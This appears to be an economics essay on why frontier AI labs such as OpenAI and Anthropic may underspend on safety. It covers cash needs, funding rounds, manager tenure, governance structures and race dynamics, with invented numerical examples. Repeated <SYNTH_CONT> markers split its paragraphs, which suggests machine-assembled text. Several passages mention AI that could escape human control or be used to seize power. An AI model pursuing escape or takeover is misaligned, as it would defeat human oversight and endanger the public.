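OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, Dina (2026) reports in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*. It plans to borrow, but has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Its suppliers already carry some of the risk. AIStockWire lists roughly $300 billion of contracts for Oracle, all of them with OpenAI. Oracle has raised $20 billion and says the OpenAI contract is now fully funded (Dina, 2026). If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle and its investors could be left with data centres that nobody else wanted at the same price.

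### The end of OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI once limited how much its investors could gain from an extreme success. When OpenAI (2019) created a company that could take outside investment, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Sam Altman said in 2021 that they had fallen to single-digit multiples, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

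A cap on returns can make an investor more cautious. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million and can choose between a certain 50-fold return and a 10 percent chance of a 1,000-fold return. Without a cap, the gamble is worth $1 billion on average and the safe choice only $500 million. If returns are capped at 100 times the investment, the gamble is worth just $100 million on average, while the safe choice is still worth $500 million. But the cap makes no difference to gambles whose best result falls below it. The cap also gave the nonprofit a convex payoff, since the nonprofit would receive the returns above the cap only if the company did extraordinarily well.

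OpenAI abolished the cap when it reorganised on October 28, 2025. All its shareholders now own ordinary stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At least one large investor wanted the change. SoftBank could have cut its planned $30 billion investment to $20 billion if the reorganisation had failed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. However, the reorganisation changed much more than the cap.

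The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and received 26 percent of its shares. It will get significantly more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This extra reward is convex, because it pays nothing for a ninefold rise. The long wait partly offsets the incentive to take risks, since a disaster in the meantime could wipe out the reward. The incentive is also weaker because the foundation's directors wouldn't receive the money themselves.

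### Suppliers that also own shares

Amazon was due to own 14.7 percent of Anthropic after its stock market listing and Google 13.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the 2025 reorganisation. All three companies also sell computing power to the labs they partly own.

An investor has less reason to want a lab to gamble if the lab also owes it money. Suppose a supplier in the first example owns 15 percent of the lab's shares and is owed $20 billion of the lab's $60 billion debt. A careful launch brings the supplier $26 billion, and a rushed one brings it $17 billion on average. But Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes, so these companies would have to influence the lab through contracts or negotiation.

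Some of those contracts reward growth. Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion in further financing that depends partly on revenue targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, paid in steps as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. A safety delay that caused Anthropic to miss a target could hold up this money, though the sums are small compared with its cash. Anthropic warned that the incentives of its largest cloud suppliers "may not be fully aligned" with its interests, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

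### Why founders may prefer the careful launch

Founders usually have most of their wealth in one company, which makes them more cautious than a fund with dozens of investments. A founder who owned 2 percent of the indebted lab would get $800 million from a careful launch. A rushed launch would give the founder a 30 percent chance of $2.8 billion and a 70 percent chance of nothing. The gamble is worth $40 million more on average, but most people would take the certain $800 million.

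In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Entrepreneurial Risk* (2010), Hall and Woodward found that founders backed by American venture capital received an average of $5.8 million when their companies were sold or listed, but almost three quarters received nothing. Hall and Woodward calculated that this prospect was worth barely more than zero to a fairly cautious person with no other fortune. People who found companies anyway may therefore be unusually fond of risk or confident of success. Founders can also become bolder after they sell enough shares to stay rich even if the company fails.

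Owners also have reason to be careful if failure would destroy future profits. Suppose the indebted lab expects to profit from later models, but only if it avoids bankruptcy now. The owners would prefer the careful launch even if those profits were worth as little as $2.9 billion today. If the lab owed $80 billion, the profits would have to be worth about $23 billion. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Keeley found a similar pattern among American banks. Those with valuable market positions took less risk, and growing competition seems to have led others to take more.

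The prospect of losing future profits should restrain the leading labs today. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, so almost all of its $1.4 trillion value depends on profits it hasn't yet earned and would lose if it collapsed. A lab that investors no longer expected to succeed would have much less to lose.

### Whether one lab will take the market

So far, no lab has kept a commanding lead in sales. OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), while Anthropic's was only about $1.2 billion in the first half of that year. But by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was selling 70 percent more than OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023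 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent and Google's reached 21 percent.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead, too, "could be fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, when its revenue grew by "only" about 45 percent. It is hard for any lab to keep the whole market when customers can easily leave.

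The cost of computing could still limit the market to a few companies. OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend around $600 billion on computing, but the figure in a July presentation was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Few companies can raise that much. If three or four labs were profitable, a runner-up would have much less reason to take risks than if only the leader made money.

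Sales figures also don't show what labs expect. If AI systems start to improve themselves quickly, a small lead could become permanent. A lab that believes this will see second place as nearly worthless, however much the second-place lab earns today. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic similarly, which could mean that they expect both to prosper, or that they expect one to win but don't know which.

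## How cash needs, funding rounds and short tenures shorten horizons

A lab pays for safety now, but much of the benefit comes years later. By then the people who set the budget may have left, and before then they may have to impress investors several times. Both shorten their horizons, so they count only part of the benefit the lab would eventually receive.

### Why managers cut useful spending even when investors aren't fooled

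*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed why managers might raise this year's profit at the expense of later years even when investors can see what they are doing. Many economists had doubted that the stock market could make managers short-sighted, because managers seemed to gain nothing from this if investors weren't fooled.

Suppose investors can see a lab's profit but not everything it spends money on. They expect every lab to have cut $100 million of useful spending this quarter to improve its results, so they subtract $100 million from each lab's reported profit. If one lab keeps the spending, investors still subtract the $100 million and undervalue its business. The lab therefore cuts the spending too. Investors then value it correctly, but it has lost the benefit of the spending.

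In Stein's model, a manager can raise this year's profit by giving up investments that would pay off next year. The manager will sell a fraction π of their shares at this year's price and keep the rest. Each extra dollar of profit leads investors to raise their forecast for every future year by α dollars, where α is between 0 and 1 and is higher when current profits are a better guide to later ones. If r is the yearly return that investors require, the manager keeps cutting until the last dollar cut lowers next year's profit by

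(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα/r).

A manager who will sell no shares requires a return of 1 + r on each dollar invested, which is best for the company. If the manager will sell a tenth of their shares, r is 10 percent and α is 0.5, the formula gives $1.83. The manager therefore turns down any investment that returns less than 83 percent in a year, although shareholders would gain from anything above 10 percent. The effect is this large because investors assume that part of the extra profit will recur every year.

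The manager's share sale can also represent other pressures, such as a company's need to issue new shares soon or the risk of a takeover while its share price is low. Stein argues that managers care more about the current share price when their company has less spare cash.

The economist Michael Jensen thought such pressure was mostly healthy because it stopped managers from wasting money on projects that served only themselves. He also pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, which seems to give managers no reason to cut them. Stein replies that prices would rise on these announcements even if managers accepted only exceptionally profitable projects. But Stein agrees that giving managers more freedom also has drawbacks.

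### Why safety spending is easy to cut

Managers in Stein's model cut spending that outsiders can't distinguish from ordinary running costs. They have little reason to cancel a new factory, because investors can see it and expect it to pay off. Much safety spending is harder to see. The computing power a lab uses to monitor its own AI agents looks to outsiders like any other computing cost, and the lab's accounts don't show the disasters that safety work prevents. A lab that neglected safety could report better results than a careful one for years if it was lucky.

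Reporting safety spending separately might protect it. Stein gives the example of Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that invested in young technology firms through a subsidiary. At first, those firms' losses didn't appear in its profits. In 1985 a change in accounting rules forced the company to include them. Its yearly investment in the firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research budget kept growing. This is only one company, and the new rules may not have caused the fall.

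Labs could publish what they spend on safety, as Anthropic did for its research computing in July. But this would protect the spending only if investors thought the spending benefited the company. If they saw it as a pure cost, publishing the figure would make a cut more attractive.

Stein expected start-ups to feel less pressure over profits, because their current results are a poor guide to their future. A money manager told him that analysts of such companies joked that they didn't worry about current earnings until they turned positive. OpenAI and Anthropic are still making losses, so investors may focus more on how fast they grow. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied how companies choose between growth and profit margins when stock market investors can shift their attention from one to the other. If investors mainly watch growth, a lab has less reason to save money on its safety team than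 to avoid safety delays, which would soon reduce its sales.

### A short horizon in the invented example

Suppose the manager of the lab in the invented example has a 20 percent chance of leaving each year and will stop caring what happens to the lab after leaving. If safety spending today would prevent a catastrophe five years from now, the manager counts only 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of the benefit. That is about $330 billion of the $1 trillion the lab would lose. The manager therefore does best by spending $2.4 billion a year on safety instead of $4.6 billion, which triples the probability of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

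The table shows the manager's best level of spending for other chances of leaving and other delays.

| Yearly chance of leaving | Benefit comes in 1 year | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 20% | $4.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 40% | $3.6 billion | nothing | nothing |

A shortage of cash can have the same effect. If a lab can raise money only by offering investors a return of 25 percent a year, a dollar of benefit in five years is worth 33 cents to it today, and it too would spend $2.4 billion. At 9 percent, the interest rate on Anthropic's chip notes, it would spend $3.7 billion. Society would also discount later benefits, but usually at a lower rate than a company short of cash would.

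Some safety work, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, can prevent harm as soon as the model is released, whereas research into how to control much more capable models may take years to be useful. A manager with a short horizon would therefore spend less on safety in total and move money from long-term research to quick improvements.

### What studies of other companies have found

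Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked finance executives what their companies might do if they were about to miss a profit target. About 10 percent replied, representing 401 companies. About 80 percent of them said they would cut spending on research, advertising, maintenance and the like, and 55 percent would delay a new project even if this cost the company a little of its value. Only 8 percent would change their accounting assumptions. Asked about smoothing profits, 78 percent said they would give up some of the company's value to do it.

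Graham and colleagues also asked executives about a project that would return 16 percent to a company whose capital cost it 12 percent. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent if the company would still meet analysts' profit forecast, and at 59 percent if the project would make it miss the forecast.

Some of the detailed results are especially relevant to labs. Among technology companies, 90 percent would cut research, advertising or maintenance, compared with 79 percent of other companies. Among companies that were losing money, 71 percent would delay a project, compared with 51 percent of profitable ones, so losses don't seem to free a company from this pressure. Staying off the stock market doesn't seem to either, since the few dozen unlisted companies in the survey were about as willing to make cuts as the listed ones.

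Executives' survey answers may differ from what they do, and the 10 percent who replied may be unusual. But they had little reason to invent behaviour that makes them look bad. The survey didn't ask about safety. Maintenance is probably the closest comparison, because skipping it saves money immediately and may cause no trouble for years.

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared listed American companies with unlisted ones of similar size in the same industries from 2001 to 2011. The unlisted companies invested substantially more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to changes in their opportunities. The difference in responsiveness disappeared in industries where share prices didn't react to news about profits, as Stein's explanation would predict. Companies that listed without raising new money invested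 less after listing than before.

However, *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used US tax returns and found that, relative to their assets, listed companies invested about as much in physical capital as similar unlisted ones and roughly 50 percent more in research and development. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), found that companies shifted their investment towards research after listing and away from it after leaving the stock market.

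Listing could have both effects, because it gives a company money for long projects but also exposes its managers to investors' reactions. Neither study is a close match for a frontier lab. The typical unlisted company in Asker and colleagues' data had assets of $1.2 million, and such companies often belong to the people who run them. An unlisted lab that has to raise tens of billions of dollars depends much more on outside investors. Asker and colleagues also found that the largest tenth of listed companies responded to opportunities much more strongly than other listed companies, so their main result may not apply to a company as large as Anthropic.

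### OpenAI's need for cash

OpenAI expects to use $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, Dina reports. A July presentation put the total from 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion, or about $1 billion a week. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, but it would still use nearly as much cash in 2027 as in 2026.

Earlier in 2026 OpenAI closed a funding round of $122 billion, according to Stan. If all the money arrives, it would last more than two and a half years at the 2026 rate. But OpenAI's plans require investors to keep providing more, so it has to care what they think of it now.

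Investors have been willing to fund work that takes years to produce a profit. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, about $19 billion of it on research and development. A lab could cut that budget to look profitable sooner, but investors are paying for the growth that better models might bring. Safety research competes for the same money and often doesn't offer the same prospect of growth.

### Funding rounds and stock market listings

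OpenAI set out in September 2026 to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). It later cut its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion because investors showed limited interest, as *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) also reports. By early December it had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time. One financial adviser described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. Even the full $20 billion would cover little more than five months of cash use at the 2026 rate.

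OpenAI's postponed stock market listing is now due in the first half of 2027. Altman gave AI safety as the reason for waiting, and also said the company needs to be able to make decisions that aren't obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Stein's model suggests that a listing could take away this kind of freedom.

The delay also made commercial sense. In June the New York Times had reported that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, mainly because SpaceX's shares had risen after its listing and then fallen sharply. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment improved, Dina reports. Altman may have been sincere about safety, but we can't tell how much it influenced the decision, because OpenAI already had commercial reasons to delay.

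By postponing its listing, OpenAI avoids having to explain its results to the public every quarter, but it still has to sell shares privately. A company with a funding round open and a listing planned for the following year has good reason to worry about its current valuation. If a safety problem delayed its next model while investors were deciding, it could lose far more than a few weeks of sales.

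Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83, and the first trades were at $111.50, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that it was the largest listing in history, ahead of SpaceX's, and that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares for individual investors.

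The listing could lengthen or shorten Anthropic's horizon. The company now has more cash, so it needs to please investors less immediately, though its computing contracts will eventually require more money. But its managers and staff can watch the share price every day, and investors will compare its results with forecasts every quarter. A falling share price is less threatening to founders who keep voting control, because nobody can take over the company without their consent. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted before the listing that investors might attack Anthropic for caution if OpenAI released a stronger model, but also that the market might value Anthropic more highly for its approach to safety.

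### How long decision-makers stay

Founders usually have the longest horizons in a lab. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and has led it since. Altman co-founded OpenAI and has run it since 2019, except for a few days in November 2023 after the board removed him. In the invented example, a founder with a 5 percent chance of leaving each year would do best to spend $4.1 billion for a benefit five years away, only a little less than the $4.6 billion that would be best for someone certain to stay.

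A hired executive is more likely to move to another company, and may plan to sell shares soon. Dechow and Sloan found in 1991 that chief executives cut research spending as they approached retirement, and Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that companies spent less on research, advertising and equipment when their managers were about to gain full ownership of shares (both studies are cited by Asker and colleagues). Executives who keep many of their shares after leaving have a longer horizon than their tenure suggests, because a later disaster would still cost them money.

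Heads of safety teams have sometimes left quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, gave it four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, so founders don't always stay either.

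Heads of safety teams, unlike chief executives, seldom set a lab's budget, so their short tenures do more to interrupt long projects than to shorten the horizons of the people who fund them. Some safety leaders may also leave because they care more about the long term than their employer does. But a new leader who expects to stay two years has reason to choose work that will show results within a year.

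### Whether labs have cut safety work for these reasons

Complaints from safety staff suggest that some safety work has lost out. Leike wrote on leaving OpenAI that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Ma reports that in September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of developing more capable systems irresponsibly. These accounts are consistent with short horizons, but equally with a race in which managers look many years ahead and think that falling behind would be fatal.

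The timing of decisions is also poor evidence that fundraising influenced them, because labs raise money so often. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. SAN reports that investors valued the company at $380 billion that month and that it raised another $65 billion in May, before it filed to go public. Almost any decision Anthropic made in 2026 came within a few months of a funding round.

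In September, two months before it listed, Anthropic also committed to embedding outside evaluators. A lab that thought only about its share price might have waited until after the listing. But the commitment was public, and Stein's model predicts cuts in spending that investors can't see.

A better test would be to track less visible safety work, such as monitoring of internal agents, through several funding rounds. If a lab cut this work before each round and restored it afterwards, while its published safety tests continued, short horizons would be a much more likely explanation than a race between labs. Outside evaluators who work inside a lab could collect this information.

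### When a short horizon matters less

Investors who plan to sell soon can still reward a company for thinking ahead. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a trader can profit from a long-term investment before it pays off, because the share price can rise as soon as other investors expect the investment to succeed. Investors clearly expect long-term investments in AI to pay off, since they pay high prices for shares in labs that are still losing money.

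Safety spending is harder for investors to reward in this way. In the invented example, cutting it from $4.6 billion to $2.4 billion saves the lab $2.2 billion a year but raises its expected loss from a catastrophe by $4.1 billion. Well-informed investors would therefore lower the lab's value by about $1.9 billion for each year of the cut. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, that is about 0.14 percent, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes. Investors would make even that adjustment only if they knew about the cut and understood how much risk it added.

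Fast progress in AI could make short horizons matter less. If a catastrophe might come next year instead of in five years, the manager with a 20 percent chance of leaving counts 80 percent of the benefit of preventing it, and spends $4.2 billion instead of $2.4 billion. Managers who expect very powerful AI soon therefore have a selfish reason to pay for precautions now, but only for ones that work quickly, since research that takes five years would come too late. The same expectation can also make a lab more eager to finish first, because the prize would come sooner.

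## When those in charge want more than profit

A lab's leaders may care about harm to outsiders even if the lab would never have to pay for it. If they do, the lab will spend more on safety than one that only maximises its own value. How much more depends on how strongly they care, who can overrule them, and what they expect their rivals to do.

### How much a little concern achieves

In the invented example, a catastrophe would cost the lab $1 trillion and everyone else $4 trillion. Suppose the lab's leaders give outsiders' losses a weight w. If w is 0.1, they would spend a dollar of the lab's money to spare strangers $10 of harm. The loss they count is

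L = $1 trillion + w × $4 trillion.

| Weight w | Loss counted | Best spending a year | Probability of catastrophe | Spending plus expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 trillion | $4.6 billion | 0.2% | $14.6 billion |
| 0.1 | $1.4 trillion | $5.3 billion | 0.14% | $12.4 billion |
| 0.25 | $2 trillion | $6.0 billion | 0.1% | $11.0 billion |
| 0.5 | $3 trillion | $6.8 billion | 0.07% | $10.1 billion |
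| 1 | $5 trillion | $7.8 billion | 0.04% | $9.8 billion |

Leaders who value a stranger's dollar a quarter as much as the lab's own would halve the risk of catastrophe and eliminate about three quarters of the avoidable cost to society. Concern for others has an even larger effect when the lab's financial incentive is weakest. A lab that would lose only $100 billion in a catastrophe spends nothing on safety if it cares only about profit. If its leaders gave a weight of 0.1 to the other $4.9 trillion in losses, it would spend $3.5 billion, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 2 percent to 0.34 percent.

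People who control a company but own little of it can be generous with its money at little cost to themselves. Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). That is about 1.4 percent of the company, so each founder pays about 1.4 cents of every dollar it spends on safety. Suppose a founder with that stake ran the lab in the example and would give up $1 of their own money to spare strangers $1,000 of harm. That founder would act as if w were 0.07 and spend $5.1 billion on safety.

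Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. With a fifth of the original stake, the founder in the example would act as if w were 0.35 and spend $6.4 billion. But this assumes that the founder no longer cares what the donated shares are worth, and a founder who wants to fund a charity has good reason to care. A founder with a small stake also loses less money by acting on other wishes, such as the wish to beat a rival.

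### What Delaware law requires

Directors of an ordinary company already have a lot of freedom to spend on safety. Courts seldom second-guess a business decision that directors make carefully and in good faith, and directors can usually argue that caution will benefit shareholders in the long run.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, has allowed them since 2013. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Under Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024), the directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public purpose. The law doesn't set a weight for each, so a board could give outsiders' losses a weight of 0.01 or 1 and say it had balanced them.

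Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. They must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made such a lawsuit much easier to bring, since 2 percent of the company is worth tens of billions of dollars. Members of the public cannot bring one, because directors owe no duty to people simply for having an interest in the public purpose. Someone injured by an AI system can still sue under ordinary liability law.

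Shareholders who do sue are unlikely to win. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains that a director's decision satisfies the law if it is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. A board that read its safety team's reports would probably pass this test whether it then approved a small safety budget or a very large one.

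Courts have had few chances to apply these rules, although nearly two dozen public benefit corporations have listed their shares or plan to, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. Directors who sell an ordinary company must normally seek the best price. In July 2026, a Delaware judge concluded in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* that this duty doesn't apply to directors of public benefit corporations. Shareholders had sued over a change of control, and the judge found that they hadn't alleged enough to overcome the legal protection for directors' decisions.

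This ruling helps leaders who want to be careful, because a lab's board could turn down the highest bidder in favour of a safer one. It doesn't help anyone who wants to make a careless lab spend more on safety. Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery", and the main machinery is its unusual share structure.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its prospectus, describes five classes of shares.

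| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
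| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specific matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. It elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share controls the other three seats, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors.

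Anthropic's trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It influences safety mainly through the directors it picks, who could vote to delay a model or replace the chief executive. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

Critics had long suspected that the trust was weaker than it looked. Before the listing, the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. Another forum post, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), reported that the agreement governing the trust was still private in October 2026.

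Anthropic created the founders' share partly to insulate its founders from outside shareholders, The Information reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Investors who want less safety spending can complain or sell their stock, but they can't outvote the founders. The share also protects the founders if they decide to spend less on safety themselves.

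### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's history shows that a legal right to control a lab may give little actual control. In November 2023 its nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Altman returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had fired him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The employees had no vote, but they could threaten to quit. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have a formal part in overruling the trust. Many own shares and many joined because they cared about safety, so they might side with either the founders or the trust.

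Since OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, its foundation has appointed the operating company's directors. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' finances, when they make decisions about safety and security. A committee of the foundation can also stop a model's release.

On paper, this is stricter than a duty to balance, and a state attorney general can enforce it without owning any shares. OpenAI's operating company also has the same benefit status as Anthropic. Axios overlooked both points when it called Anthropic's status "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's foundation. The main weakness of OpenAI's arrangement is that almost the same people sat on both boards after the reorganisation, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

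Google DeepMind has no comparable protection. It belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes. It spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, may care a great deal about safety, but Alphabet's management can overrule him. But Alphabet's profits from search and advertising also make DeepMind less dependent on outside investors, and a catastrophe would put those profits at risk.

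### When caring leaders race harder

In the earlier example of a race, each dollar of safety spending also cost the lab a dollar of expected prize money. A lab that ignored outsiders spent $3.2 billion, which left a 0.4 percent risk. Leaders who counted outsiders' losses in full would spend $6.4 billion and lower the risk to 0.08 percent. But leaders who care about outsiders may still cut safety spending if they think a rival would do more harm.

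Now suppose those leaders believe that outsiders would suffer $1 trillion more harm on average if the rival won. Each $1 billion of safety spending lowers the lab's chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points, which adds $2 billion to the harm they expect. Each dollar of safety spending now costs them $4 in all, and their condition becomes

50 × e^(−s/2) = 4.

They spend $5.1 billion, and the risk doubles to 0.16 percent. If they thought the rival's victory would do $4 trillion more harm, they would spend only $3.2 billion, which is what leaders who didn't care about outsiders at all would spend. Above $4 trillion, caring more about outsiders would lead them to spend less. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, labs take fewer precautions when they mind losing more strongly.

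In the example, $4 trillion is most of the cost of a catastrophe, so fearing only that the rival was somewhat more accident-prone wouldn't bring a leader to that point, though fearing that the rival would use AI to seize power permanently easily could. Leaders who want to win also have a motive to think badly of their rivals, and nobody can check such a belief until it is too late.

### Whether a caring lab can keep its influence

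A leading lab could afford the extra spending. In the example, raising safety spending from $4.6 billion to the $7.8 billion that is best for society would cost $3.2 billion a year, less than 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Slower growth and wary investors could hurt the lab more. Axios suggested that Anthropic's benefit status might make some investors value its shares less. If that status had lowered the offer price by 10 percent, Anthropic would have raised about $8 billion less from the public, but demand at the listing was strong, so there is little sign of such a discount.

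Even a small difference in growth can matter after several years. Suppose two labs start with equal revenue, and the careful one grows by 80 percent a year while its careless rival doubles. After five years, the careful lab has 37 percent of their combined revenue. More of the most powerful models would then probably come from the careless lab, even though neither lab's leaders had changed their minds.

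Leaders also get replaced. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' share at Anthropic lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. The trust would then have much more power, so its members' priorities matter. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, was one of the original trustees in 2023 but left the following year. The four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

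### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges.

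The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. By November 24 there were more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The Center backed the statement with three charges (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*). Anthropic's own documents largely support two of them. The company dropped its promise to pause alone, and Mowshowitz also found that self-improving AI was central to the business plan in its prospectus. The third charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, is harder to judge. In 2024 the company asked California's legislators to narrow a safety bill, then wrote that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed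 a different California bill that required labs to publish their safety plans.

Labs usually reply that a lab that held back alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives labs a reason to loosen their commitments again. Both claims can be true at once, as in the race models.

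Anthropic's racing and its abandoned promise are weak evidence of its leaders' motives. Its refusal to give the US government unrestricted use of its models is better evidence that its leaders want more than profit, because it cost the company federal business. But the statement's criticism applies even if they mean well. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Leaders who believed this about their company would feel justified in taking risks that a purely selfish company might avoid.

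## Why diversified investors would gain from more safety and seldom obtain it

Many of a lab's shareholders also own shares in banks, airlines and other companies that an AI catastrophe would damage. Hansen and Lott (1996) pointed out in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers* that such investors want each company to maximise the value of their whole portfolio rather than its own value. They would therefore like a company to stop doing anything that costs their other companies more than that company gains.

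*Controlling Externalities* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2023) gives the example of a shareholder who owns 60 percent of one company and 7 percent of each of ten others. Unless the first company spends $110 on precautions, it will do a total of $1,000 of damage to the other ten. The shareholder's share of the cost is $66 and their share of the damage avoided is $70, so they benefit from the precautions even though the company that pays for them gains nothing.

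Condon (2020), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, applied this reasoning to climate change. Investors with shares in most large companies, known as universal owners, may want an oil company to cut its emissions even if that lowers the company's value, because a warmer climate would hurt the rest of their portfolio.

### An investor who owns the whole market

In the invented example, a catastrophe costs everyone $5 trillion, including $1 trillion for the lab. Suppose another $2 trillion falls on other listed companies, which are worth $100 trillion in total, and the remaining $2 trillion falls on people and on property outside any portfolio. An investor who owns the same fraction of every listed company takes into account $3 trillion of the loss, which is the lab's part plus the other companies' part.

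| Who decides | Loss counted | Best spending a year | Probability of catastrophe | Spending plus expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | $1 trillion | $4.6 billion | 0.2% | $14.6 billion |
| An owner of the whole market | $3 trillion | $6.8 billion | 0.07% | $10.1 billion |
| Society | $5 trillion | $7.8 billion | 0.04% | $9.8 billion |

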